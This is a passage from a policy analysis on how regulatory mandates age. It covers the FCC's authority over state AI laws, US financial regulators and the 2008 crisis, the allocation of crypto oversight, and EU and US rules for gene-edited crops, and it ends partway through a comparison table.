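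The old flexibility had these costs, but it also let the FCC respond to changes in the market without waiting for Congress. In 2002 it could encourage cable companies to build, and in 2015 it could act against discrimination after the courts had ruled out the other ways of doing so. Neither decision was foolish, but the commission's position came to depend on which party had the majority. Earlier, in the Computer Inquiries, commissions under presidents of both parties had revised the rules in much the same direction. Bressman and Stack found that reversals as frequent as the later ones are unusual among federal agencies, so broadband is a poor guide to what delegation normally leads to. But AI, like broadband, has rich companies and organised campaigners on opposing sides, and a regulator with similar freedom over AI could easily end up reversing itself as often.

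Congress could have kept some of this flexibility, even after *Loper Bright*, by stating in the Act that the FCC may define "information service". The legislators instead expressed their hope for flexibility in a report, which did not protect the FCC's reading of the Act.

### The FCC and state AI laws

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FCC to consider whether state AI laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act. FCC Chair Brendan Carr said in September that the commission was exploring whether it could override "heavy handed" state laws. Experts interviewed for Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) doubted that the commission had the authority.

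Carr pointed to section 253 of the Act, which Congress wrote in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. It bars state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. In *Build America* (2025), a notice of inquiry adopted on 30 September, the FCC asked mainly about the permits and fees that companies face when they lay cables. It also asked about state or local laws that try to "govern or limit uses of" AI (quoted in part by PYMNTS).

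INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use section 253. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce also supported the inquiry. Their position could hold in some cases. A telephone company might use AI to route calls or predict faults, and if a state restricted that so severely that the company couldn't run its network, which is possible in theory, the FCC would have a reasonable case for overriding that particular law.

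But most state AI laws have nothing to do with running a network. In December 2025, 23 attorneys general told the FCC that their laws covered matters such as AI used to set rents, new kinds of consumer scam, and the right to opt out of important automated decisions. They argued that none of this was "remotely related" to entering or operating telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. They also complained that the FCC had not defined AI, which they regard as a form of software, as Regulatory Oversight notes.

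President Trump had meanwhile asked the FCC to consider a broader measure, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Under his executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on the standard within 90 days of the Commerce Department publishing a list of state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

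Carr told a Senate committee six days later that he would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, said at the same hearing that the commission's authority was "very dubious", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). She pointed out that the Communications Act does not mention AI and that Congress had passed no federal AI framework for the FCC to apply.

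The main legal objection comes from the broadband cases. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, an essay by Public Knowledge, a consumer group that favours net neutrality, starts from the rule that an agency can override state law only where it has power to regulate. Section 253 protects telecommunications services. A chatbot isn't one, since it processes what the user types and returns something new. If AI fits anywhere in the Act, it is an information service, over which the FCC has very little power. Republican commissioners fought for years to put broadband in that category to limit the FCC's power over it, and the Sixth Circuit has now made it much harder to reclassify.

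Public Knowledge also argues that AI may not qualify as an information service, because such a service has to work "via telecommunications" and AI reaches people over broadband, which is no longer a telecommunications service. This seems strained, because the Act defines telecommunications and telecommunications service separately, and broadband still involves transmission however the law classifies it. The point makes little practical difference, since classifying AI as an information service wouldn't give the FCC the power it needs.

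Ancillary authority is the other possible route, and the FCC has used it to override state regulation of internet telephone calls. But courts have refused to extend it to what happens before or after a transmission, such as when the FCC tried to require anti-copying technology in television sets. Training and testing an AI model are even further removed from transmission. The FCC could avoid this limit by classifying AI as a telecommunications service, but that would make AI companies common carriers, which neither the administration nor the industry wants.

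In June 2026 the FCC proposed limits on how long state and local governments may take to process cable permits and how much they may charge. The proposal treats state regulation of broadband prices as another burden presumed unlawful, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026). The FCC argues that the same cables often carry both broadband and telephone service, so a burden on one can obstruct the other. If the courts accept this, the FCC will recover some power over state broadband rules without reclassifying broadband. The argument would help the FCC much less with AI, which is not part of the cable.

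Section 253 may not allow even this narrower plan. In a statement published by the FCC, a commissioner supports seeking comment but reads the section as letting the commission override state rules one at a time, after examining each, not by a general rule. The commissioner asks whether any other reading could survive *Loper Bright*. Reply comments closed on 5 November 2026.

As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding on AI disclosure. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that it still hadn't come out, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It lists the executive order, a White House framework for legislation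 and a proposed FTC policy statement, but no action by the FCC.

Congress could settle the question by granting the power or by overriding state laws itself, but it has not passed a comprehensive AI law. One House bill would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers for three years, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

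## Divided financial regulators, shadow banking and crypto

In the broadband dispute, the FCC administered both categories a service might fall into, but in American finance a product's category often determines which agency regulates it. For example, bank deposits and money market fund shares have different regulators, though people use both to hold cash they may need next week.

### A regulator for each kind of firm

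Congress built the system one agency at a time, usually after something had gone wrong. In 1863, during the Civil War, it created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to supervise banks with federal charters. It founded the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in 1913 after a banking panic. In 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, it added the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to guarantee deposits. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce new laws on stocks and bonds. In 1974 it put a new Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in charge of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.

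None of these agencies was created early in its industry's history. Americans had been trading stocks for well over a century when Congress created the SEC. The agencies' mandates still went out of date, so a legislature that waits until it understands an industry can't count on writing a mandate that lasts.

Labonte (2023), in *Who Regulates Whom?*, explains that jurisdiction usually depends on a firm's charter rather than what it does. Two firms can therefore do the same thing under different rules. Regulating by charter is practical because anyone can check whether a firm has a bank charter. If the law covered everything that works like a bank, officials and judges would have to argue about each new product. But a firm can sometimes choose its regulator by choosing its legal form, and a new product may fit none of the forms.

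The agencies also have different goals and powers. Bank regulators can order a bank to take fewer risks or hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first), and they can close it. The SEC mainly makes companies tell investors about their risks, and it generally can't stop them from taking those risks.

### How a run can happen outside a bank

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money for years. If too many customers want their money at once, even a sound bank can run out of cash. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the Federal Reserve largely ended these bank runs after 1933. In return, banks accepted supervision and a legal limit on the interest they could pay.

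That limit did little harm until inflation rose. By 1980 banks were paying each other as much as 20% for overnight loans, but the limit kept interest on most deposits below about 6%. *Shadow Banking*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report on the 2008 crash, describes how investment firms took advantage by setting up money market funds. These funds invested customers' cash in short-term loans to governments and big companies and paid higher interest than banks could. Customers could take their money out daily, and from 1977 Merrill Lynch let them write cheques. The funds grew from $3 billion in 1977 to $1.8 trillion in 2000. Congress began to remove the interest limit in 1980, but by then the funds were well established.

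Money market funds became an important part of shadow banking, which is bank-like borrowing and lending in securities markets. Suppose a company puts $95 million that it will soon need for wages into a money market fund. The fund lends the money overnight to an investment bank through a repurchase agreement, or repo. The investment bank sells the fund $100 million of mortgage bonds for $95 million and promises to buy them back the next day for slightly more than it received. The $5 million difference between the bonds' value and the sale price, called a haircut, protects the fund if the bonds lose value. By renewing the deal every day, the investment bank can use overnight loans to fund bonds that last for decades.

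If the fund gets nervous, it may lend only $80 million against the same bonds. The investment bank then has to find $15 million by the next morning and may have to sell bonds to get it. If other firms are also selling, this becomes a run by lenders rather than depositors, because falling prices make lenders more nervous and they demand even bigger haircuts.

Earlier crises had exposed risks in shadow banking. In 1970 the Penn Central railway defaulted on its commercial paper, which is short-term company debt without collateral, and lenders stopped renewing similar loans to other companies. In 1982 two securities firms defaulted on repos. The Federal Reserve helped calm the market both times. According to the commission, both markets emerged stronger and kept growing. In the years before 2008, shadow banking supplied more funding than traditional banks did. The early crises could have prompted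 Congress to revise the regulators' mandates, but the successful rescues made that seem less urgent.

### What each regulator could see in 2008

The SEC regulated money market funds by limiting what they could buy, how long their loans could last and how much they could lend to one borrower. It did not make them hold capital, and no insurance covered their customers. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, told the commission this was "kind of a free ride".

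On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Reserve Primary Fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors in a money market fund like this one expected always to get back $1 a share, but the fund had lent Lehman $785 million. Within days, investors took about $300 billion out of similar funds, and the Treasury guaranteed the money that remained. The SEC could see what the funds owned, but it had no insurance scheme or lending power to stop a run.

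The Cato Institute (2022) doubts that panic simply spread from fund to fund. It cites an official finding that professional investors made 95% of the net withdrawals and tended to withdraw more from funds whose sponsors were in trouble. Funds run by a dozen firms accounted for nearly three-quarters of the industry's $202 billion cut in commercial paper holdings. This is good evidence that investors were selective, but a selective run could still do a lot of damage because companies that had relied on those funds had to find the money elsewhere.

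The SEC also oversaw the investment banks that borrowed through repos. Its rules required their brokerage arms to hold enough capital to repay customers, and from 2004 it supervised the five largest groups as a whole under a voluntary programme. One of them, Bear Stearns, ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities. It was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. It collapsed in March 2008 because lenders stopped renewing its loans. Days earlier, the SEC's chairman had expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks. The SEC could see Bear Stearns's loans but couldn't replace them, and the Federal Reserve, which could lend in an emergency, did not supervise the firm.

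American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. Its unit AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, which promised, for a fee, to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities and similar debts. The unit stopped selling this cover in December 2005, when it had about $80 billion outstanding. Many of the contracts also obliged AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG had set aside no reserves for this.

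AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated thrifts, or savings banks. AIG came under this agency because it had opened a thrift in 2000. Finn (2010), in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, gave the agency's account to a congressional panel. The thrift had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. In 1959 and 1967, Congress had written the law on companies that own thrifts, chiefly to stop an owner from endangering the thrift and its depositors. The law's purpose stayed the same while the owners grew into global conglomerates, which is a clear case of drift.

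Finn testified that the agency had never had authority to protect the wider economy from a company like AIG. *September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on AIG's rescue, counters that European law required large foreign groups to have a home-country supervisor for the whole group, and that the agency had lobbied for that role. The agency also had the legal power to examine AIG Financial Products. In July 2007 it looked briefly at the unit's swaps and judged the risk too small to measure. A week later Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral.

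John Reich, a former head of the thrift agency, told the commission that his agency supervising AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant". The agency began an in-depth review only in September 2008, ten days before AIG asked for a rescue. On 12 September AIG had about $9 billion in cash. Three days later the rating agencies downgraded it, which triggered another $13 billion in collateral demands. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion the next day, and the government eventually committed $182 billion.

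AIG also had problems with securities lending. Its insurance companies had lent out securities for cash and invested much of the cash in mortgage bonds. This portfolio reached $90 billion. State insurance regulators supervised the companies, and by Finn's account regulators had approved the agreements that governed the investments. So part of the collapse began in ordinary regulated insurance companies, and not because a new product fell outside an old definition.

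| Business | Regulator | What it could see | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money market funds | SEC | What each fund owned | Capital rules, insurance, power to lend |
| Investment banks' repo borrowing | SEC | Capital and borrowing at the five largest groups | Power to lend, a tradition of supervising for safety |
| AIG's credit default swaps | Office of Thrift Supervision | The whole group, if it looked | Expertise, a mandate beyond the thrift |
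| AIG's securities lending | State insurance regulators | The insurance companies' investments | Control over the parent company |

### Gaps that people chose

Outdated mandates don't seem to fully explain the crash, since regulators with enough power also failed to prevent it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Federal Reserve could have set national standards for mortgage lending, but it didn't act in time to stop the worst loans. The SEC could have required the investment banks to hold more capital. Where regulators lacked authority, the commission added, they could have asked for it.

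The gap in derivatives law was deliberate. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked for comments on whether to regulate swaps and other derivatives that firms traded privately. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed her, and Congress temporarily blocked the CFTC from acting. In December 2000 Congress passed a law that put most of these contracts outside the authority of both the CFTC and the SEC. The commission believes that this deregulation also stopped state insurance regulators from treating AIG's swaps as insurance, which would have required AIG to hold reserves against them.

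The old law helped produce this choice. It generally required futures to trade on an exchange, so a private swap might have been void if a court had decided it was really a future. Banks had signed trillions of dollars' worth of swaps and wanted certainty, which a full exemption gave them. But lighter rules for swaps were also possible, because Congress had let the CFTC grant exemptions since 1992. The people in charge mostly thought the market could regulate itself.

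The 2008 crash is weaker evidence that early mandates are dangerous than it first appears. An old cap on deposit interest drove money out of the banks, and an old thrift law gave AIG an unsuitable supervisor. But much of the remaining damage came from officials who had modern powers and saw no reason to use them, and a better-drafted statute would not have changed their minds.

### Would a single regulator have done better?

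The Congressional Research Service's *Who Regulates Whom?* (2009) notes that the United States had never attempted a wholesale reform like Britain's in 1986, which reorganised regulators across industry lines. Britain later went further with its Financial Services Authority, which took over bank supervision in 1998 and had its full powers by 2001. Because the Authority covered banks, insurers and securities firms, a British company could not escape it by changing its legal form.

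In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had relied on short-term borrowing in financial markets. The Financial Services Authority admitted in its own review that it had supervised the bank badly. A year later the government had to rescue the much larger Royal Bank of Scotland. The authority's statutory goals included maintaining confidence in the market and protecting consumers, but Parliament made financial stability an explicit goal only in 2010. In 2013 Parliament split the authority in two, with one body for the safety of firms and another for their conduct.

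Ireland had a single regulator too, and its banks failed. Australia had separate regulators for safety and conduct, and none of its big banks failed, though Chinese demand for Australian exports also helped. These cases suggest that merging agencies does little to help when supervisors share the market's mistaken beliefs, but they are too few to show that any one structure is best.

Defenders of the American system argue that overlapping regulators catch each other's errors. If two agencies each miss one dangerous firm in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. In August 2008, for example, the thrift agency told the New York Federal Reserve that it was comfortable with AIG's access to cash, and the New York Fed disagreed. The FDIC also viewed Washington Mutual, a huge thrift that failed that September, less favourably than the thrift agency did, and pressed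 for a worse official rating.

Neither disagreement came early enough to help much. The New York Fed had no authority over AIG, and the thrift agency resisted the FDIC's lower rating for months. Regulators' mistakes were also correlated, because many regulators relied on the same credit ratings and similar models. A second regulator can be useful, but it needs access to the firm, the power to act and a different way of judging risk. An AI regulator and an existing consumer agency might check each other if each did its own testing, but a second agency would add little if both relied on the same company report.

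### What Dodd-Frank changed

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after Lehman failed. The act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and divided its work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. Thrifts kept their separate charter, though Labonte writes that they had come to differ little from banks.

The Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole system, so the total number of agencies did not fall. It made larger hedge funds register with the SEC and brought most swaps under regulation. Congress again divided the swaps by legal category, giving the SEC those on one company's debt and the CFTC those on a broad index of companies' debts. Insurance stayed mainly with the states.

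The most flexible new power let the council place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the economy. Congress didn't have to predict which kind of company that would be. The council designated AIG and three others in 2013 and 2014. MetLife, an insurer, persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. The council still had the power, but officials had become less willing to use it as the crisis receded. Labonte describes the same cycle in financial regulation generally, in which Congress usually adds authority after a failure and trims it during a boom.

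The SEC continued to regulate money market funds. It tightened their rules twice, but when the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, investors again rushed to withdraw their money, and the Federal Reserve again set up an emergency lending programme.

### Why futures have their own regulator

In 1974 most futures were contracts on farm products. Farmers and food companies used them to protect against price changes, so it made sense for the congressional agriculture committees to oversee the CFTC. But Congress defined "commodity" broadly enough to cover almost anything underlying a futures contract. Exchanges soon offered futures on interest rates and, from 1982, on stock indexes. Financial contracts came to dominate the market, yet the agriculture committees still oversee the CFTC, while the banking and financial services committees oversee the SEC.

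Whether a financial product survives can depend on which regulator has jurisdiction over it. In the late 1980s, several stock exchanges designed a product that tracked a basket of shares. The SEC approved it, and futures exchanges sued. In 1989, a federal appeals court in Chicago found that the product was both a security and a future. Because the CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction over futures, the stock exchanges could not sell it.

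A merger would probably remove such disputes, and the Treasury proposed one in March 2008. But it would have left at least one set of congressional committees with less influence and less attention from a rich industry that donates to campaigns. Futures exchanges also prefer the CFTC, partly because they can usually list a new contract after certifying its compliance themselves. Like other groups that protect old mandates, they have a strong reason to defend the arrangement. A better argument for keeping two agencies is that each understands its own market, since futures exist largely to move risk between businesses, while stocks raise money from the public.

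### Crypto and the orange groves

A crypto token is an entry in a shared digital record, called a blockchain, that people can trade without going through a bank. Whether a token is a security depends mainly on a 1946 Supreme Court case about the Howey company. Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to visitors who knew nothing about farming, and offered to grow and sell the fruit for them. The Court had to decide whether this was an "investment contract", which the securities laws list as a type of security.

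Under the Supreme Court's Howey test, an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from somebody else's efforts. The Court chose "a flexible rather than a static principle" so that promoters could not escape the law by inventing new schemes. The test can cover a start-up that sells tokens to pay for software it promises to write. It is much harder to apply to bitcoin, because no company runs bitcoin or makes promises to its buyers.

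The SEC first applied the test to a token in a 2017 report. The definition was flexible enough to cover tokens, but the duties that follow from it were rigid. A company that issues securities must publish accounts and describe its managers. Years after a token's launch, there may be no company left to do this, even though people still trade the token. Early AI mandates could have the same problem if they define AI broadly but attach duties that only one kind of developer can perform.

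The SEC mostly answered such questions by suing companies instead of writing rules. Its chairman from 2021 to 2025, Gary Gensler, maintained that the law was clear and that most tokens were securities. Lawsuits let the agency act against frauds without spending years on new rules, but a company might learn what the law required only when it lost in court. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, formally asked for rules in 2022. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 an appeals court found that the agency had not properly explained its refusal.

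The SEC's case against Ripple, filed in December 2020, shows how unpredictable the results could be. Ripple had raised money by selling a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that about $730 million of direct sales to institutions were investment contracts, because those buyers knew their money was going to Ripple and expected it to raise the token's value. She held that about $760 million of sales on exchanges were not, because those buyers couldn't tell whether they were buying from Ripple or another seller.

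This gave professional investors more protection than the public, which is odd for a law meant to protect ordinary investors. Within weeks, another judge in the same courthouse rejected the distinction in a different case. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in August 2025, so no higher court settled the question. Congress had not changed the definition of a security, but by then the SEC had abandoned its case against Coinbase and had a new chairman, Paul Atkins, who thinks most tokens are not securities.

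If a token isn't a security, it is usually a commodity, as the CFTC decided about bitcoin in 2015. The CFTC fully regulates bitcoin futures, but in ordinary purchases of bitcoin itself it can only pursue fraud and manipulation after the fact. It can't make an exchange register or keep customers' money separate from its own. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers' accounts were short by about $8 billion. FTX also owned a small American derivatives exchange that the CFTC did regulate, and the money of that exchange's customers was safe. The comparison is imperfect because the businesses differed, but the gap in the law would lead one to expect this result.

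### Stablecoins and the market structure bill

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, normally one dollar. The issuer takes in dollars, invests them and gives them back on request, much like a money market fund. In March 2023 Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, revealed that it had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

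The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers to back every dollar of stablecoins with cash or safe short-term assets. Under the act, these stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities. Supervision again depends on the issuer's legal form. The regulator of an insured bank also oversees the bank's stablecoin subsidiary, the OCC oversees other federal issuers, and smaller issuers can choose a state regulator.

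The Act also forbids issuers to pay interest, but it did not stop the "rewards" that some exchanges were already paying to customers who held stablecoins with them. Banks complained that these rewards defeated the purpose of the ban. Congress had partly recreated the problem that gave rise to money market funds, because it limited interest at one kind of firm while customers could still get a return from another. The reserve rules should make stablecoins safer than money market funds were in 2008, but most people have never had to redeem a stablecoin in a crisis under the new law.

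Congress has not settled who should regulate the rest of the crypto market. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134. The bill would make the CFTC the main regulator of trading in tokens that count as digital commodities and leave the SEC in charge of much of the fundraising. A token could move between the two agencies as its blockchain came to depend less on any one company. That is a sensible attempt to allow for change, but the agencies and the courts would have to decide when a blockchain had become independent enough.

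In the Senate, the bill involved both the banking and the agriculture committees. On 15 September 2026 it failed a procedural vote that would have let senators begin debating it. The vote was 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026), and the bill needed 60 votes. It failed despite President Trump's support, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports. The industry's money was not enough to advance it either, although crypto companies had been the largest corporate donors of the 2024 election cycle.

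The CLARITY Act was still pending in mid-November 2026, and Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican supporter, was still trying to win over Democrats (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). Democrats won control of Congress in that month's elections, and the bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). If it expires, its supporters will have to start again in both chambers, more than nine years after the SEC first applied the orange-grove test to a token.

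## Genetic engineering under a new European law and old American ones

The United States and Europe both decided how to regulate genetically engineered crops before farmers there grew any commercially, and they made opposite choices. In 1986 the White House divided the work among three agencies, which were to use laws they already had. In 1990 the European Community, which later became part of the European Union, adopted a law written for the purpose. Gene editing later caused problems for both systems.

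### Europe's list of techniques

The European directive of 1990 and its 2001 replacement apply to any non-human organism whose genes have been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Anyone who wants to plant or sell such an organism needs a safety assessment and an authorisation, and must label and trace the product.

Read literally, this would have covered plants that breeders had been producing since the late 1920s by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and keeping the few useful seedlings. The Rio Red grapefruit came from this method. The drafters therefore exempted mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of mutations, and explained in the preamble that they did not mean to regulate techniques with a long safety record. But the exemption itself included no date or list of methods. The 2001 directive let the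 European Commission update several technical annexes as science advanced, but not the one that contained this exemption.

In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often leaves a small mutation there. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) repeats Doudna's comparison of CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel. Others have compared transgenesis, the older method of inserting genes from unrelated species, to a blacksmith's hammer. An edited plant may contain no foreign DNA, so its developer could reasonably argue that the exemption for mutagenesis covered it.

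The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in July 2018, in a case that a French farmers' union had brought over herbicide-tolerant crops. The court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had recommended the broader reading. The judges instead relied on the preamble and held that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since 2001. They reasoned that the new methods might carry risks similar to those of transgenesis, and that these methods let people produce altered varieties much faster and in much larger numbers than random mutation does.

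The point about speed is serious, since a safe rate of mistakes per plant could still produce many mistakes if breeders released far more new plants. But under the ruling, a breeder who irradiated thousands of seeds and found one useful mutation could sell the plant without an authorisation under this law, even if it carried many other mutations that nobody had looked for. Oddly, a breeder who made only that one change with CRISPR needed the full authorisation.

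It was also hard to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they can't tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence, as the preamble to the EU's new law acknowledges. An inspector who suspected that a grain shipment came from edited plants would have to rely on the paperwork.

### The new European law

The Commission concluded in April 2021 that the old law was not fit for regulating some of these plants, and it proposed a replacement in July 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2025. According to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*, 18 countries with about 66% of the EU's population backed it, above the required 65%. Parliament and the Council adopted the law on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force a month later. According to the European Commission, it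 will apply from 17 July 2028. The Commission first has to settle what applicants must submit, so as of December 2026 every edited plant in the EU still falls under the old rules.

The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), creates two categories. Plants in category 1 are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms once an authority has verified their status. A plant altered by targeted mutation can qualify if each insertion or substitution is no longer than 20 DNA letters and no stretch that codes for a protein has more than three changes, including deletions, which can be any length. Breeders may also add longer pieces of DNA from plants they could have crossed with it. The total can't exceed 20 changes per copy of the genome, so maize, which has two copies, may have 40 changes, and bread wheat,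 which has six, may have 120. All other plants made with these techniques go into category 2 and still need an authorisation.

The new European law only partly judges plants by their genetic characteristics instead of the technique used to make them. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes it as doing so, which Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted. But the technique still matters first, because the law covers only certain kinds of editing and leaves transgenic plants under the 2001 directive. The next test is the number of genetic changes, which is a feature of the product but doesn't show what the product does. A single changed letter of DNA can make a crop survive a weedkiller, while a hundred others may do nothing noticeable.

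Legislators evidently saw this problem, because they excluded herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants from category 1 however few changes they contain. They acknowledge in the preamble that herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet an edited herbicide-tolerant sunflower needs an authorisation under these rules, which don't cover a sunflower given the same tolerance by conventional breeding.

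The new law is easier to revise than the old one because the Commission can change the numerical criteria by delegated act as knowledge of natural mutation improves. But the law covers only plants. In an updated version of their review, Regnault-Roger and colleagues list the lack of a similar route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among its limitations. Adding one would take new legislation. The law's built-in review is also slow. The first report is due three to seven years after the first decision on a plant, and a full evaluation two to three years after that. If the first decision comes in 2028, the evaluation could be as late as 2038.

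The law might not survive that long in its present form. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review it, and a group including the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has brought a separate case, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the Austrian association for food made without genetic engineering, supports Slovakia. Its *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) objects that most edited products will lose the labelling and traceability that the association's members depend on. Seed will still carry a label, but food won't. The members built their businesses on the old definition, so they have the kind of stake in an existing rule that Pierson's theory of path dependence describes.

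### America's plant-pest trigger

The American plan of 1986 made the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) responsible for plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for food safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to regulate products by their characteristics and risks, not by how they were made. Because the plan needed no new statute, agencies could carry it out quickly. USDA had rules by 1987, seven years before the first engineered whole food, a slow-softening tomato, reached American shops.

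But USDA had no law about engineered plants, so it used its laws against plant pests, which are organisms such as insects, bacteria and viruses that damage plants. Its rules covered an engineered organism if it contained DNA from a plant pest, or if USDA decided that it was likely to be a pest itself. So despite the principle, whether the rules applied depended on the process used to make the organism.

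Most early engineered crops met this test because of how developers made them. Developers commonly used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry new genes into plant cells after removing its disease-causing genes. Many also switched on the new gene with DNA from a virus that infects cauliflowers. Either ingredient gave USDA a legal reason to oversee a crop's field trials, even though neither made the crop a pest.

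A developer who used neither a plant pest nor its DNA could avoid USDA's rules. In 2011 USDA told the lawn-care company Scotts that it had no authority over a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had shot the genes into the plant on tiny metal particles and used no pest DNA. In 2016 USDA gave the same answer about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. The mushroom seems harmless, but the grass was more worrying because it could spread and cross with wild relatives, and glyphosate would no longer control it.

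These plants could still come under other agencies. The EPA regulates plants that produce their own pesticide, and the FDA offers developers a voluntary consultation on food safety. But USDA could do little about risks unrelated to plant pests. Even when it had jurisdiction, it had to stop regulating a crop entirely once it found that the crop was not a pest, and could not set conditions on how farmers grew it.

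### The 2020 rule and the court

*USDA Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service Modernizes Its Approach*, a law firm's note, recounts that USDA began revising its rules under George W. Bush and went through three proposals. The final version came out in May 2020. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and that posed no extra pest risk. For other engineered plants, USDA reviewed each combination of crop, trait and mechanism of action only once, and it no longer mattered whether the plant contained pest DNA.

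Some reviews took about 41 days on average. More than 200 crops went through the new process in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Federal Judge Vacates USDA Rule Regulating Biotech Crops*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would now escape oversight. Developers could also decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, without telling USDA.

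On 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the whole rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* explains that the court found the rulemaking process deficient. USDA returned to its pre-2020 rules, although its earlier decisions stayed valid. It restarted the old procedures in stages, and developers could not petition for the release of a regulated crop until March 2025.

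For some plants this made oversight looser, which can't be what the rule's critics wanted. Under the 2020 rule, a new plant like the Scotts bluegrass would have needed a review because conventional breeding could not have produced it. It needs none under the restored rules if it contains no pest DNA and USDA has no other reason to suspect it is a pest. But a harmless edited plant may need a full petition because a little bacterial DNA remains in it.

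USDA sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 8 June 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), the plan included exemptions for plants that the EPA already regulates and for products USDA had reviewed and released. The replacement is an interim final rule, which skips the proposal stage. That saves time but gives opponents an obvious argument in court, a particular concern because the last rule failed on procedure.

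USDA was still using the old petition process in late 2026. In August it deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that nearly wiped out the species (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). In November it announced another petition, for an engineered maize.

### Comparing the two

| | European Union | United States |
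|---|---|---|
| First official sign of a misfit | Court ruling, 2018 | USDA's attempts at revision, begun by 2005 |
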